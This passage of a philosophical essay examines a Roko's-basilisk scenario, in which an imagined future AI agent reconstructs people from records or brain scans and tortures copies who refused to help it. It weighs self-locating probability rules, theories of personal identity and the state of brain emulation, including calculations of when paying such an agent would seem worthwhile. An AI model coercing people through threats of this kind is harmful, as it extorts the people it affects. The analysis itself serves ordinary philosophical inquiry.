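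That restriction may not be enough for Weatherson's last case. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise, he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates who hear the same story, and roll once for both. He will repeat this with twice as many duplicates each time until he rolls a 6. For each Odysseus, the next roll gives a one-in-six chance of torture. But if there turns out to be one Odysseus, he is tortured; if there are three, two are; and if there are seven, four are. Counting this way makes torture more than 50 per cent likely, although the number of Odysseuses is almost certain to be finite. The puzzle arises because that number has no upper limit, so it doesn't arise for an agent with a fixed stock of computers.

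Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that rationality never requires a particular credence in a purely self-locating belief, and that in practice such credences just encode a person's goals. If she is right, a Dr. Evil whose goal is to protect the original may act as if he is the original, and the Force can influence him only if he also cares about duplicates. But her view doesn't tell him what to do if he wants to avoid being in pain himself, whichever of the two he is.

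### What a duplicate of Nora would have to share with her

Elga requires Dup to be like Dr. Evil only in the present. Dup doesn't have to be the same person as Dr. Evil, and his memories don't have to be true of him. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, although the Force made him minutes ago. A subjective duplicate is therefore enough for Nora's agent.

This standard is still hard to meet with records. Suppose that while the original Nora writes her refusal, she has a stiff neck, hears rain on the window and thinks about a quarrel with her sister that she has never mentioned to anyone. The agent has the text and date of her message. It can fill in the rest by giving its being a sore knee, traffic noise and a quarrel with a brother, all of which will seem real to that being. But a being with those experiences isn't in the original Nora's state, so Indifference doesn't require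 her to take seriously the possibility that she is that being.

The agent could try to match her by luck. If her unrecorded experience consisted of 20 independent yes-or-no details, each equally likely to be yes or no, about one random attempt in a million would get them all right. With 100 such details, about one in 10³⁰ would. Records usually omit far more than 100 details about any moment of a person's life.

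Small errors matter too, as another of Weatherson's cases shows. Dr. Evil puts a woman named Dakota and her duplicates in 1,000 cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart. If Dakota had to give equal credence to being in each of two neighbouring cells, she would have to think she was as likely to be in a red cell as a green one, even while looking at green walls. Weatherson therefore counts two situations as similar only if every situation indistinguishable from one is also indistinguishable from the other. By that standard, neighbouring cells are not similar, and neither are Nora's situation and that of a being whose experience differs from hers by even a barely noticeable shade.

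However, this protects Nora less than it seems to. Her stiff neck shows that the original has one only if she is the original. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, illustrate the difficulty with a model of ten possible worlds. Each world contains ten people who all have different experiences, so nobody has a duplicate. In every world, nine of the ten are deceived about their surroundings, and the experience that belongs to the undeceived person changes from world to world. Even so, a person who begins by giving equal credence to all 100 positions and then learns which experience she is having should be 90 per cent confident that she is deceived.

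Nora's case has the same structure if an invented Nora is as likely to have a stiff neck as the real one. With nine reconstructions for one original, she would have to be 90 per cent confident that she is a reconstruction, even if no two of the ten feel alike. Elga's principle doesn't lead to this result, because the original has the stiff neck in one possible world and a reconstruction has it in another. The result requires a stronger principle, which Dogramaci and colleagues call Strong Center Indifference: before taking any evidence into account, one should give equal credence to every position within the same world, whether or not the experiences match. If only Elga's principle is true, Nora's private experiences spare her this conclusion. But if the stronger one is true, they help her rule out only reconstructions that would feel recognisably different, perhaps because their surroundings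 were blurred or their memories had obvious gaps.

The need to invent memories also affects how much Nora can trust her own. Elga assumes that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, so Dr. Evil can rely on his as an accurate account of Dr. Evil's life while doubting that he lived it. A being made from a few messages couldn't rely on most of its memories even as an account of the original person's life. If Nora thinks she may be such a being, she also has to doubt much of what she believes about the world, including whatever made her think the agent was possible.

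### How likely Nora is to be a duplicate

A perfectly honest organisation has told Dr. Evil that one duplicate of him exists, whereas Nora has only a friend's warning about the year 2100. Suppose she has credence *r* that the agent will run *N* duplicates of her and torture those that refuse, and credence 1 − *r* that there will be none. Under Elga's principle, her credence that she is a duplicate, given that the duplicates exist, should be *N*/(*N* + 1). The principle doesn't cover whether the number of duplicates should affect her credence that they exist.

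One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if one were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. If Nora counts only observers in her exact state, her credence in the agent's plan stays at *r*, and her credence that she is a duplicate is

*rN* / (*N* + 1).

The rival rule, the self-indication assumption, treats the fact that one exists as evidence for worlds with more observers in one's situation. The world with duplicates contains *N* + 1 observers in Nora's state instead of one, so its weight rises from *r* to *r*(*N* + 1), while the other world keeps its weight of 1 − *r*. The total is 1 + *rN*, and her credence that she is a duplicate is

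*rN* / (1 + *rN*).

The two rules give very different results when *N* is large.

| *r* | *N* | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 trillion | 1 in a billion | 0.999 |

If the torture is as bad as losing $100,000 and paying costs $1,000, Nora has reason to pay once her credence in being a duplicate exceeds about 1 per cent. With *r* at 0.001 and 1,000 duplicates, she refuses under self-sampling and pays under self-indication. Under self-sampling, the agent cannot raise her credence above *r* by making more duplicates. Under self-indication, she might pay even if she had thought the agent almost impossible, provided that it would make enough duplicates of her.

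Philosophers argue about the same choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty on Monday if it lands heads, or on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say one-half, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. Elga says one-third, which is also the answer self-indication gives. He supposes that the researchers toss the coin only on Monday night. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of one-half, because the toss of a fair coin is still to come. "Heads and Monday" is then as likely as "tails and Monday". "Tails and Monday" is also as likely as "tails and Tuesday", so each of the three has a probability of one-third.

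A version of his argument counts against self-sampling in Nora's case. Suppose she learns that she is the original and that it really is 2030. Whether the agent will run 1,000 duplicates in 2100 is then an ordinary question about the future, and one would expect her credence to be 0.001, as it was before. Self-indication gives that result, but self-sampling lowers her credence to about one in a million, because if the duplicates were going to exist, she would probably have been one of them. It is strange that she could become so confident about a machine's plans seventy years away just by learning who she is. But it is also strange that self-indication lets an agent make its own existence believable by planning to run more copies. The dispute over the two rules continues, and the readings in Elga's *Decision Theory* (2025), for a graduate seminar at Princeton, include Matthew Adelstein's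 article "Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed".

Nora could also reject indifference and favour the possibility that she is not deceived. Dogramaci and colleagues examine this option because indifference has sceptical consequences well beyond the Dr. Evil case. Under indifference, if physicists found good evidence that most beings with our experiences are brief random fluctuations of matter, we would have to doubt either the physics or our own surroundings. Dogramaci and colleagues represent the bias by a discount factor, so a factor of 0.1 gives each deceived position a tenth of the credence of an undeceived one in the same world. With 1,000 duplicates and *r* at 0.001, that factor reduces Nora's self-indication figure from 0.5 to about 0.09, but the agent can bring it back to 0.5 by making ten times as many duplicates.

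The bias also has odd effects. Imagine an undeceived person lives on Monday and a fair coin is tossed that night. If it lands tails, another undeceived person lives on Tuesday, and if it lands heads, a deceived one does. Someone who supposes it is Monday should give heads a credence of one-half. But if the deceived person is weighted by a factor of 0.1, the heads world gets 1.1 shares of credence in total and the tails world gets 2, so the initial credence in heads is only about 35 per cent, although the coin is fair.

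Elga is uneasy that, given indifference, the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his state of mind and all due to be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands that would be tortured for refusing to surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions more. Nora can't make any brains, but a rival agent might torture duplicates of her that pay. Which punishment she should fear more then depends on how likely each agent is to exist and how many duplicates she expects it to run.

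### Whether asking the question is evidence

In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong user tries to build a basilisk using only people's uncertainty about which observer they are. The user imagines people asking themselves whether to do all they can to create an observer who will ask the same question and suffer horribly for answering no. Anyone who answers no risks being such an observer, created by someone who answered yes.

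To show that this risk is large, the user compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers the question. In the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers, nearly all of whom are considering it. A person is then 10,000 times as likely to be considering the question if the second hypothesis is true. Someone who is considering it, and who had given the second hypothesis one chance in a million, should raise that probability to about 1 per cent.

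The user calls this self-sampling, but it gives a far more alarming result than the self-sampling formula for Nora because it counts different observers. Nora compared herself only with beings in exactly her state, whereas the user counts everybody, including the billions who never think about basilisks. If Nora did the same, her credence in being one of 1,000 duplicates would rise from about 0.001 to about 0.5, almost exactly the self-indication figure. In the comments, the user came to doubt the argument after reading a post by Stuart Armstrong. They reasoned that each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is *me*, so the number of other observers may be irrelevant.

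Even if the counting is right, it doesn't favour answering yes. The user concedes that the same reasoning supports any hypothesis on which most observers are having one's present thoughts. The hypothesis that the universe is full of simulated people who will suffer if they answer *yes* gets the same factor of 10,000. To prefer one hypothesis to the other, a person needs an independent reason to think it more likely. General arguments that we live in a simulation don't provide one. Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than at the ground level of reality, but someone could accept this and still have no idea what the simulators want.

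Commenters objected that an agent gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. The user answered that it would gain if it feared that it was in a simulation itself and would suffer for being lenient, which would give it a causal motive. One commenter replied that an agent with this fear would try to please its own simulators, which probably wouldn't involve spending resources on people who died long ago. It would punish those people only if it thought its simulators wanted them punished, and the simulators might need the same fear about simulators of their own.

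## Whether a reconstruction would be the same person

If Nora is the original and fears only for herself, the pain of a being that wakes in 2100 can frighten her only if she believes that being is a continuation of her.

A reconstruction that is exactly like the original person may still not be her. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, and still be two balls. If somebody paints one of them red, it is numerically identical with the white ball it used to be, meaning it is the same ball. Similarly, a man may expect marriage to make him a different person and still expect to be alive afterward. Parfit says that people who worry about their own future are worrying about numerical identity.

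### Three beings that might be Nora

The answer may depend on where the agent gets its likeness of Nora, so it helps to have three versions of the story.

- A preserved brain: Nora's family doesn't cremate her, and a company preserves her brain. In 2100 the agent slices it up, records the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and runs the result on a computer as an emulation.
- Records: the family cremates her, as before. The agent builds a mind that fits her messages, posts and recordings and her friends' recollections, and invents whatever they leave out.
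- Chance: the agent has no trace of Nora. It generates artificial people with random characters and memories, and one of them happens to match the Nora of 2040 in every detail.

The agent can't torture any of these beings unless the being has experiences. *Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), treats whether an upload is conscious as a separate question from whether it is the same person. Some theorists think only biological systems can be conscious, in which case a computer running Nora's emulation feels nothing. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of.

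Chalmers defends the functionalist side by imagining a man whose brain is replaced piece by piece with silicon parts that do exactly what the old parts did. The man behaves as he always has and still says he is conscious. Either his experience vanishes when one tiny part changes, or it fades while he sincerely reports that nothing has happened, or it continues. Chalmers finds only the last easy to believe. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part of a brain does. It also applies more directly to the emulation than to a mind built from records, which copies none of Nora's neurons. The agent could address this by starting with a working model of some human brain and adjusting it until it fitted her.

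Even a conscious being with exactly Nora's organisation might be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and therefore has the same kind of experiences. Someone could kill either one without killing the other, so the twin's survival wouldn't save Chalmers if he were killed.

### Psychological continuity

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century think a person survives as whoever inherits her mental life in the right way. The simplest version of this view relies on memory alone. Eric Olson's *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an old objection to it. An elderly woman remembers being a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the elderly woman has forgotten the fine. The memory view then implies that the elderly woman is the lawyer and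 the lawyer is the student, but the elderly woman is not the student, which is impossible.

Parfit avoids this result with chains of psychological connections. A later person is directly connected to an earlier one if, for example, she remembers one of the earlier person's experiences, carries out one of her intentions, or still holds one of her beliefs. The two are strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next, and psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections links them. On Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a later person is Nora if she is continuous with Nora, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with Nora.

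Parfit distinguishes three versions by what counts as the right cause. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. On this version, the emulation isn't Nora because the agent sliced up her brain, and a mind built from records isn't her either. If the agent had revived her brain instead, the result might have been Nora.

The wide version accepts any reliable cause. Under it, an accurate emulation is Nora, and a mind built from records is Nora only if the records reliably reproduce enough of her mental life. The widest version accepts any cause at all. Suppose a friend who gets half her stories about Nora wrong happens to tell a true one, and the agent gives its creation a matching memory. The widest version counts that memory as a connection to Nora, even though the friend is too unreliable a source for the wide version.

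The chance double fails on all three versions. Nothing in Nora's life caused its apparent memories, reliably or otherwise.

Parfit prefers the wider versions. He thinks continuity with an unusual cause is just as good as the ordinary kind, and compares it to artificial eyes. If a device gave a blind man visual experiences that depended on the objects in front of him, someone might refuse to call it seeing, but it would be just as good as seeing.

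The condition that nobody else is continuous with Nora leads to the strongest objection. Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. On the wide version, the replica is the traveller. If scientists on Jupiter's moon Io later build a second replica from the same information, the man on Mars then ceases to exist and a new person takes over his body, although nobody on Mars notices any change. The criterion violates both requirements in the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection: whether a future person is you should depend only on the relation between the two of you, and such an important fact shouldn't depend on a trivial one.

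### Organisms, brains and souls

Olson is a leading defender of the view that people are biological organisms. On this view, a later being is Nora if it is the same living animal, whatever it remembers. The emulation is not that animal, and neither is the mind built from records or the chance double. Olson argues that the organism in your chair seems able to think, so if you are something else, two thinkers are reading this sentence and you can't tell which one you are.

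The usual objection to the biological view is based on brain transplants. If surgeons moved Nora's brain into another woman's head, most people would expect Nora to wake up in the new body. The biological view implies that she would stay behind with an empty skull, just as she would stay behind if she donated her liver. Olson concedes that this counts against the view but thinks other considerations outweigh it. He also suggests that our intuition about transplants is less secure than it seems. If a tumour would kill you unless surgeons gave you a healthy donated brain, it isn't obvious that you couldn't survive the operation, even though you would lose all your memories.

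Other philosophers think survival requires enough of the brain but not the rest of the body. They would accept a revived brain as Nora but not an emulation. Still others think a person needs her original body to survive. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they believe that if someone burned their bodies and scattered the ashes, even God could only make a replica of them.

Some philosophers think identity depends on a soul or on some further fact beyond bodies and mental states. Alexander Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, leans toward the soul view and believes the soul stays with a living body even if the person loses her memory. If he is right, examining Nora's records or her preserved brain won't show whether the agent has made a continuation of her. The difficulty with this view is that nobody can check where the soul went.

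### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person survives as her closest continuer, meaning the later being most closely related to her, as long as the relation is close enough. Chalmers explains that, on this view, whether an emulation is the same person depends on what happened to the original. If the agent destroyed Nora's brain while scanning it, the emulation is her closest continuer and is therefore Nora. If the brain survived and the agent revived it, the revived woman is Nora and the emulation is a copy.

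A mind built from records could also be Nora if it is close enough and nothing closer exists. But suppose her family was wrong to think her brain had been cremated, and someone finds it in a freezer in 2110 and revives it. The mind built from records then no longer qualifies as Nora, although nothing about it has changed. The chance double presumably doesn't qualify either, because a continuer has to develop out of the earlier person in some way.

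The main objection to Nozick's theory, which Chalmers reports, is that many people will think their survival can't depend so heavily on what else exists. This resembles Williams's objection to the psychological view. Nozick's theory does better when the candidates are unequal, because one of them can be the closest. If the agent starts two identical emulations, neither is closest.

### A pattern that can run again

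According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky thinks that no instance of a person is the original. In his view, each instance is a process that runs the person, and she should care about any of them as she cares about herself. *Roko's basilisk* traces this idea to 1990s discussions of duplicated minds on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists.

On this view, an accurate emulation is Nora. The chance double is her too, since only the pattern matters, whatever its origin. A mind built from records is Nora only if its pattern matches hers. The double therefore has a better claim to be her than a mind the agent carefully fitted to her messages, even though the agent made the double without knowing anything about her.

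It is hard to see how several running copies could all be one person. Suppose the agent tortures one emulation of Nora while another sits comfortably in a garden. If both are Nora, she is in agony and comfortable at the same time. Someone who thinks both are Nora can compare her to a novel with many printed copies, where what happens to one copy needn't happen to the others. But then it's unclear why she should fear one copy's pain as her own, since burning one copy of a novel doesn't harm the novel.

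Pruss imagines ten computers running the same intelligent program, with an eleventh that corrects any that starts to differ from the others. One can argue that they run ten minds or only one. Pruss thinks the number of persons must always be an objective fact, so he concludes that computers probably can't be persons. If he is right, none of the agent's programs is Nora, because none of them is a person. Others may conclude that some questions about the number of persons have no answer. In that case, an agent that threatened to torture 1,000 Noras on synchronized computers might be threatening to torture only one.

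The table sets out the verdicts, on the assumption that the reconstruction is conscious and that the agent makes only one.

| Theory | Emulation of a preserved brain | Mind built from records | Chance double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, narrow cause | No | No | No |
| Psychological, wide cause | Yes, if the scan is accurate | Only if the records reliably reproduce enough of her | No |
| Psychological, widest cause | Yes | Only if enough of its mind depends on hers | No |
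| Biological | No | No | No |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if the brain is gone | Perhaps, if nothing is closer | Presumably not |
| Pattern | Yes | Only if the pattern matches | Yes |

### Are records the right kind of cause?

Chalmers calls rebuilding a person from records "reconstructive uploading". The records might include medical scans, genetic material, audio and video recordings, the person's own writing and what others said about her. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these, because all human brains have much in common, which limits the possibilities. Detailed brain images and a great deal of video might in principle be enough to produce something close to a working equivalent of the original.

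Chalmers then asks whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein. An optimist would compare it to waking Einstein from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had been created. If the records are brain scans, the process is ordinary uploading with a delay, so Chalmers thinks people should give the same answer about survival in both cases. He thinks much the same options plausibly apply to other kinds of records. His instincts favour optimism about uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload him.

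Parfit's traveller also reaches Mars as a record, a radio message that describes his cells. If the replica is the traveller, the information's time in a medium outside the brain can't by itself be what is wrong with Nora's reconstruction. Pruss would reply that a record of memories is not a life. He imagines printing out a robot's memories, destroying the electronic copy, and later having a typist or a trained monkey type them back in. He thinks the robot clearly doesn't exist while only the printout does. But someone who accepts the wide version can agree that nobody exists in the meantime and still think that the person returns, much as a watch exists again after a repairer reassembles it.

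In another of Parfit's cases, a climber falls and is knocked unconscious. His companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but Parfit denies that this is a real memory, because people never remember the last moments before such an accident and the apparent memory came only from the companion's story.

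Some of the reconstruction's memories would be like this. If a friend describes Nora's fortieth birthday and the agent builds in a memory of it, that memory comes from the friend's experience of the party, not Nora's. But Nora's experience of refusing caused her to write about it, and her message then caused the reconstruction to remember it. That causal chain includes her mind, although it also includes a server and an AI. The climber's case is therefore a stronger objection to using other people's testimony than to using her own writing.

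The details that the agent invents have no such link. Nora never told anyone about the quarrel with her sister. If the agent correctly guesses that they quarrelled, the reconstruction resembles her in this respect only by luck, as the chance double does in every respect. A mind built from records would have some features that depend on Nora, some that match her by accident and some that don't match her at all. On the psychological view, only the features that depend on her count towards its being the same person.

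### Several minds that fit, and several copies

Suppose three different minds fit Nora's records equally well. Each would have written her messages, but one resents her sister, another adores her and the third rarely thinks about her. The agent picks one at random and builds the resentful one. The number of minds that fit depends on how much the records reveal.

Williams's reasoning about the replicas on Mars and Io suggests that this mind isn't Nora. If the agent had built all three in the same way, they couldn't all have been her, and none would have had a better claim than the others. But the relation between Nora and the resentful mind is the same whether or not the agent builds the other two. So if that relation wouldn't be enough to make it Nora when the others exist, it isn't enough when they don't.

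If the agent makes several exact copies, every copy is Nora on the pattern view, but none is on Parfit's criterion. The philosopher David Lewis offered another answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the multiple-occupancy view. On this view, if there will be two copies, there were two people all along, sharing one body and thinking the same thoughts until the copies diverged. Two people would then be reading the friend's warning in 2030, and each would have one torture to fear.

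Under Parfit's criterion, a single emulation of Nora in 2100 would be her, so she has reason to fear its torture even if she cares only about survival in the strict sense. If the agent starts a second emulation, neither is her, and if strict survival is all she cares about, she has nothing to fear on her own account. An agent that made more copies to frighten her more would therefore remove the threat.

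### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit thinks identity is not what people should care about. He imagines that a surgeon divides his brain and puts one half into the body of each of his two brothers. People do survive with half a brain, so if only one transplant succeeded, Parfit would wake up in that brother's body. If both succeed, he can't be both of the resulting people, and it would be arbitrary to pick one, so he concludes that he is neither. But he thinks this outcome isn't as bad for him as death, because his relation to each resulting person is the same as it would be if the other transplant had failed.

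Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, whatever its cause. He calls this relation R. Identity is relation R holding with only one future person. He thinks this uniqueness may matter a little, because two such people who both want to finish the same book or live with the same woman will get in each other's way, but it can't make the difference between survival and death.

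If he is right, Nora has about as much reason to fear the pain of each of two emulations as she would have had to fear the pain of one. She can't escape by dividing, either. Parfit quotes David Wiggins's remark that a criminal could hardly avoid responsibility by arranging his own fission, though Parfit leaves open whether each half should serve the full sentence of twenty years or only ten.

Parfit's view also helps answer an objection in *Roko's basilisk*, that Nora won't feel the torture of a simulated Nora. In 2030 she doesn't feel the toothache she will have in 2039 either, but she still has reason to visit the dentist. The objection works only if her relation to her older self has something that her relation to the simulation lacks. Some philosophers think it does. Parfit cites Thomas Nagel, who wrote that a replica made after his brain was destroyed wouldn't be him and that its survival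 wouldn't be as good as his own. Parfit admits that many people would agree with Nagel about such cases.

### Fear of a pain without memories

Williams tested such reactions in "The Self and the Future" (1970) by describing one procedure in two ways. In the first, a machine swaps all the memories and character traits of two people. Before it starts, each chooses which body will receive a large sum of money and which will be tortured. It seems sensible for each to want the money to go to the body that will have his memories, as the psychological view suggests.

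In the second description, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds, one after another, that you will have forgotten this conversation by then, that he will erase all your other memories, and that he will give you someone else's. None of these additions makes the prospect less frightening. Losing your mind before the torture sounds like another misfortune. But the man is describing what happens to one person in the exchange. Pruss considers a similar case, in which someone erases a person's memory before torturing her. Someone who thinks the body or the brain makes her the same person should fear the pain, while someone who thinks memory does can pity the victim without fearing for herself.

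If the second reaction is right, fear for oneself doesn't depend on memories. Nora would then have reason to fear the torture of her own body at ninety, even if dementia had erased her memories of 2030. But she would have no such reason to fear for a mind that has her memories but not her body. Someone who trusts the first reaction will think the opposite. Williams's story shows how much these fears depend on how the case is described, so Nora shouldn't judge the agent's plan by how frightening it sounds when her friend describes it.

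### How much of Nora would be there

In a 1971 article, Parfit rejected the common belief that any future experience either will or won't be mine, with nothing in between. Connectedness comes in degrees, and if what matters does too, Nora's reason to fear a reconstruction may be weak but not zero.

Jurgis Karpus and Anna Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, apply this idea to chatbots and robots that imitate particular people. They suggest that a few psychological connections extend a "sliver" of someone's personhood, while many connections mean that the person continues. Between these extremes, there is no definite answer to whether the replica is the same person. They expect the replicas people actually build to be less connected to the original than a person usually is to her own past or future self.

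They leave open whether a replica has to be conscious to have any of these connections. If it does, an unconscious chatbot contains none of Nora, although it could pass her beliefs on to people who talk to it. If it doesn't, even an unconscious program might contain a small part of her, though the agent couldn't torture it. How well a program imitates a person is not a good measure of how much of that person it contains. Researchers trained a language model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing, with his consent, and even experts found it difficult to tell its answers from his.

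Karpus and Strasser accept that books and conversations could also extend slivers of people, so that part of Parfit lives on in readers who adopt his views. They acknowledge that some people will take this as proof that the theory is wrong. Such a sliver is of little use to the agent. If Nora persuades a friend that nobody should give in to threats, the friend carries a sliver of her, but torturing the friend would hardly count as torturing Nora.

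In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious artificial person who dies in a parachuting accident. Her friends restore her from a five-month-old backup, and she feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. This seems more like amnesia than death. If the backup were ten years old, the loss would be much worse, and if it dated from when she was five, the loss would be very like death. Schwitzgebel thinks imperfect backups also form a continuum, from small errors nobody would mind to a being that merely resembles Shriya.

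He also asks whether the restored Shriya should go to prison for a crime that the earlier Shriya committed in July. She could argue that if somebody had installed the March backup in a second body immediately, that second Shriya wouldn't have been responsible for the July crime, and that her own case differs only in that the installation came later.

Nora's reconstruction could use the same argument if most of the agent's records date from before 2030. Suppose the reconstruction remembers her life up to 2028 and knows nothing about the threat. It would then never have refused anything, which would give a just agent a reason to leave it alone. The date also matters to Nora's fear, because the reconstruction branches off from her life in 2028 and doesn't continue the woman who reads the warning in 2030. Parfit describes a traveller whose scanner fails to destroy him, so he can talk to his replica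 on Mars a few days before he dies on Earth. Parfit thinks having the replica is about as good for that man as ordinary survival. The connection would be weaker after two years apart, and weaker still after twenty.

### What philosophers answered

Chalmers reports that 931 professional philosophers answered a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. About 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The rest were undecided, didn't know the issue or gave another answer. PhilPapers also asked whether a person would survive teletransportation with new matter.

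| Group | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 38% | 31% |
| Psychological view | 67% | 22% |
| Biological view | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact view | 33% | 47% |

The 2009 survey had no question about uploading. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly twice as many philosophers said uploading was death as said it was survival. Both questions concern copies that draw on a complete original brain, so we can't infer from either how many philosophers would accept a reconstruction built from Nora's messages as Nora. It would be surprising if more philosophers accepted it than accepted those copies, since the agent has much less to work with.

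### What the theories imply for the threat

Let *w* be Nora's concern for the reconstruction's pain as a fraction of her concern for her own, so that *w* is 1 if she fears it just as much and 0 if it means nothing to her. If the agent has complete records of her choice, she has reason to pay when

*ewH* > *C*.

If the punishment is as bad as losing $1 million, paying costs $1,000 and *e* is 1 per cent, *w* must be above 10 per cent for paying to be worthwhile. Doubt about the theories affects *w* in the same way as a partial likeness does. Suppose Nora thinks the psychological view has a 40 per cent chance of being right. She also thinks that, if it is right, a mind built from her records would contain a tenth of what matters. If she gives the reconstruction no weight on any other view, *w* is 4 per cent and she refuses to pay. For an accurate emulation of her preserved brain, *w* would be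 40 per cent and she would pay.

The agent might make up for a poor likeness by making more copies. If *w* is 4 per cent and Nora's concern for each copy adds up, torturing three copies would be enough, because three times 4 per cent is more than the 10 per cent needed. If she instead divides a fixed amount of concern among all the copies, making more gains the agent nothing. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's essay similarly argues that whether a punishment deters criminals with backups depends on how they care about their copies.

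On the biological view, *w* is zero for every reconstruction of a dead Nora, unless she pities it as she would a stranger. If survival requires her brain, she can protect herself by choosing cremation. On the wide psychological view, she would also have to destroy her records. Chalmers, who wants to be reconstructed, jokes that he writes about uploading partly so that a later civilisation will rebuild him to prove him wrong. On the pattern view, a double could still arise by chance after Nora's records were destroyed, but this is so unlikely that she could reasonably ignore it.

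*Roko's basilisk* suggests that identifying with one's copies is an arbitrary choice that gives power to anyone who can make them. If so, Nora has a motive not to identify with hers. But she can't choose separately for good and bad futures. If she regards an emulation of herself as a stranger when the agent tortures it, she has no reason to pay a company to preserve her brain in the hope that someone kinder will wake her.

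## Recovering a mind from a preserved brain

If a company preserves Nora's brain when she dies, the brain gives the agent of 2100 better material for reconstructing her mind than any collection of messages would. Researchers call copying an entire brain into a computer "whole brain emulation."

Specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing met in Oxford in May 2007 to discuss how to do this. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* page describes emulation as a formidable problem, but one that researchers could apparently solve by extrapolating current technology. The workshop led to a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review the progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

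### From tissue to a running model

Emulating a preserved brain would take five steps.

1. Preserving: soon after death, somebody treats the brain with chemicals that hold its cells in place, and then stores it.
2. Scanning: a machine cuts the brain into slices a few tens of millionths of a millimetre thick and photographs each one with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. This step destroys the brain.
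3. Mapping: software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Inferring behaviour: modellers work out how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, how readily each neuron fires, and how all this changes with experience.
5. Running: a computer runs the model, preferably connected to a real or virtual body so that it has something to sense and to move.

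The fourth step is especially hard with a dead brain. Researchers who study a living animal can record its neurons' activity and adjust their model until it reproduces the recordings. Nora's agent would have no recordings of her neurons, so it would have to infer from their structure how they behaved. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They propose learning the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger brains. The agent could do the same, and by 2100 it might have learned the rules from other people's living brains.

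Following Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulations from simulations, which only reproduce behaviour. A language model trained on a person's diary will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. An emulation can still be inaccurate if the modellers get the causes slightly wrong.

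### The roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its first wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work. They pieced it together from several worms, and it showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Others have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of one.

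One reason is that signals don't always follow the wiring. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram would suggest, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

The most complete model that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons and a virtual body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards attractive chemicals much as a real worm does. But its builders checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from only five real ones. The wiring diagram showed which neurons to connect but not what the connections do, so the builders adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

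Another group left out the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best network could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

One worm's wiring diagram is also a poor substitute for another's, because as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. If human brains vary at least as much, the agent can't use a stranger's wiring diagram in place of Nora's.

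### The fruit fly

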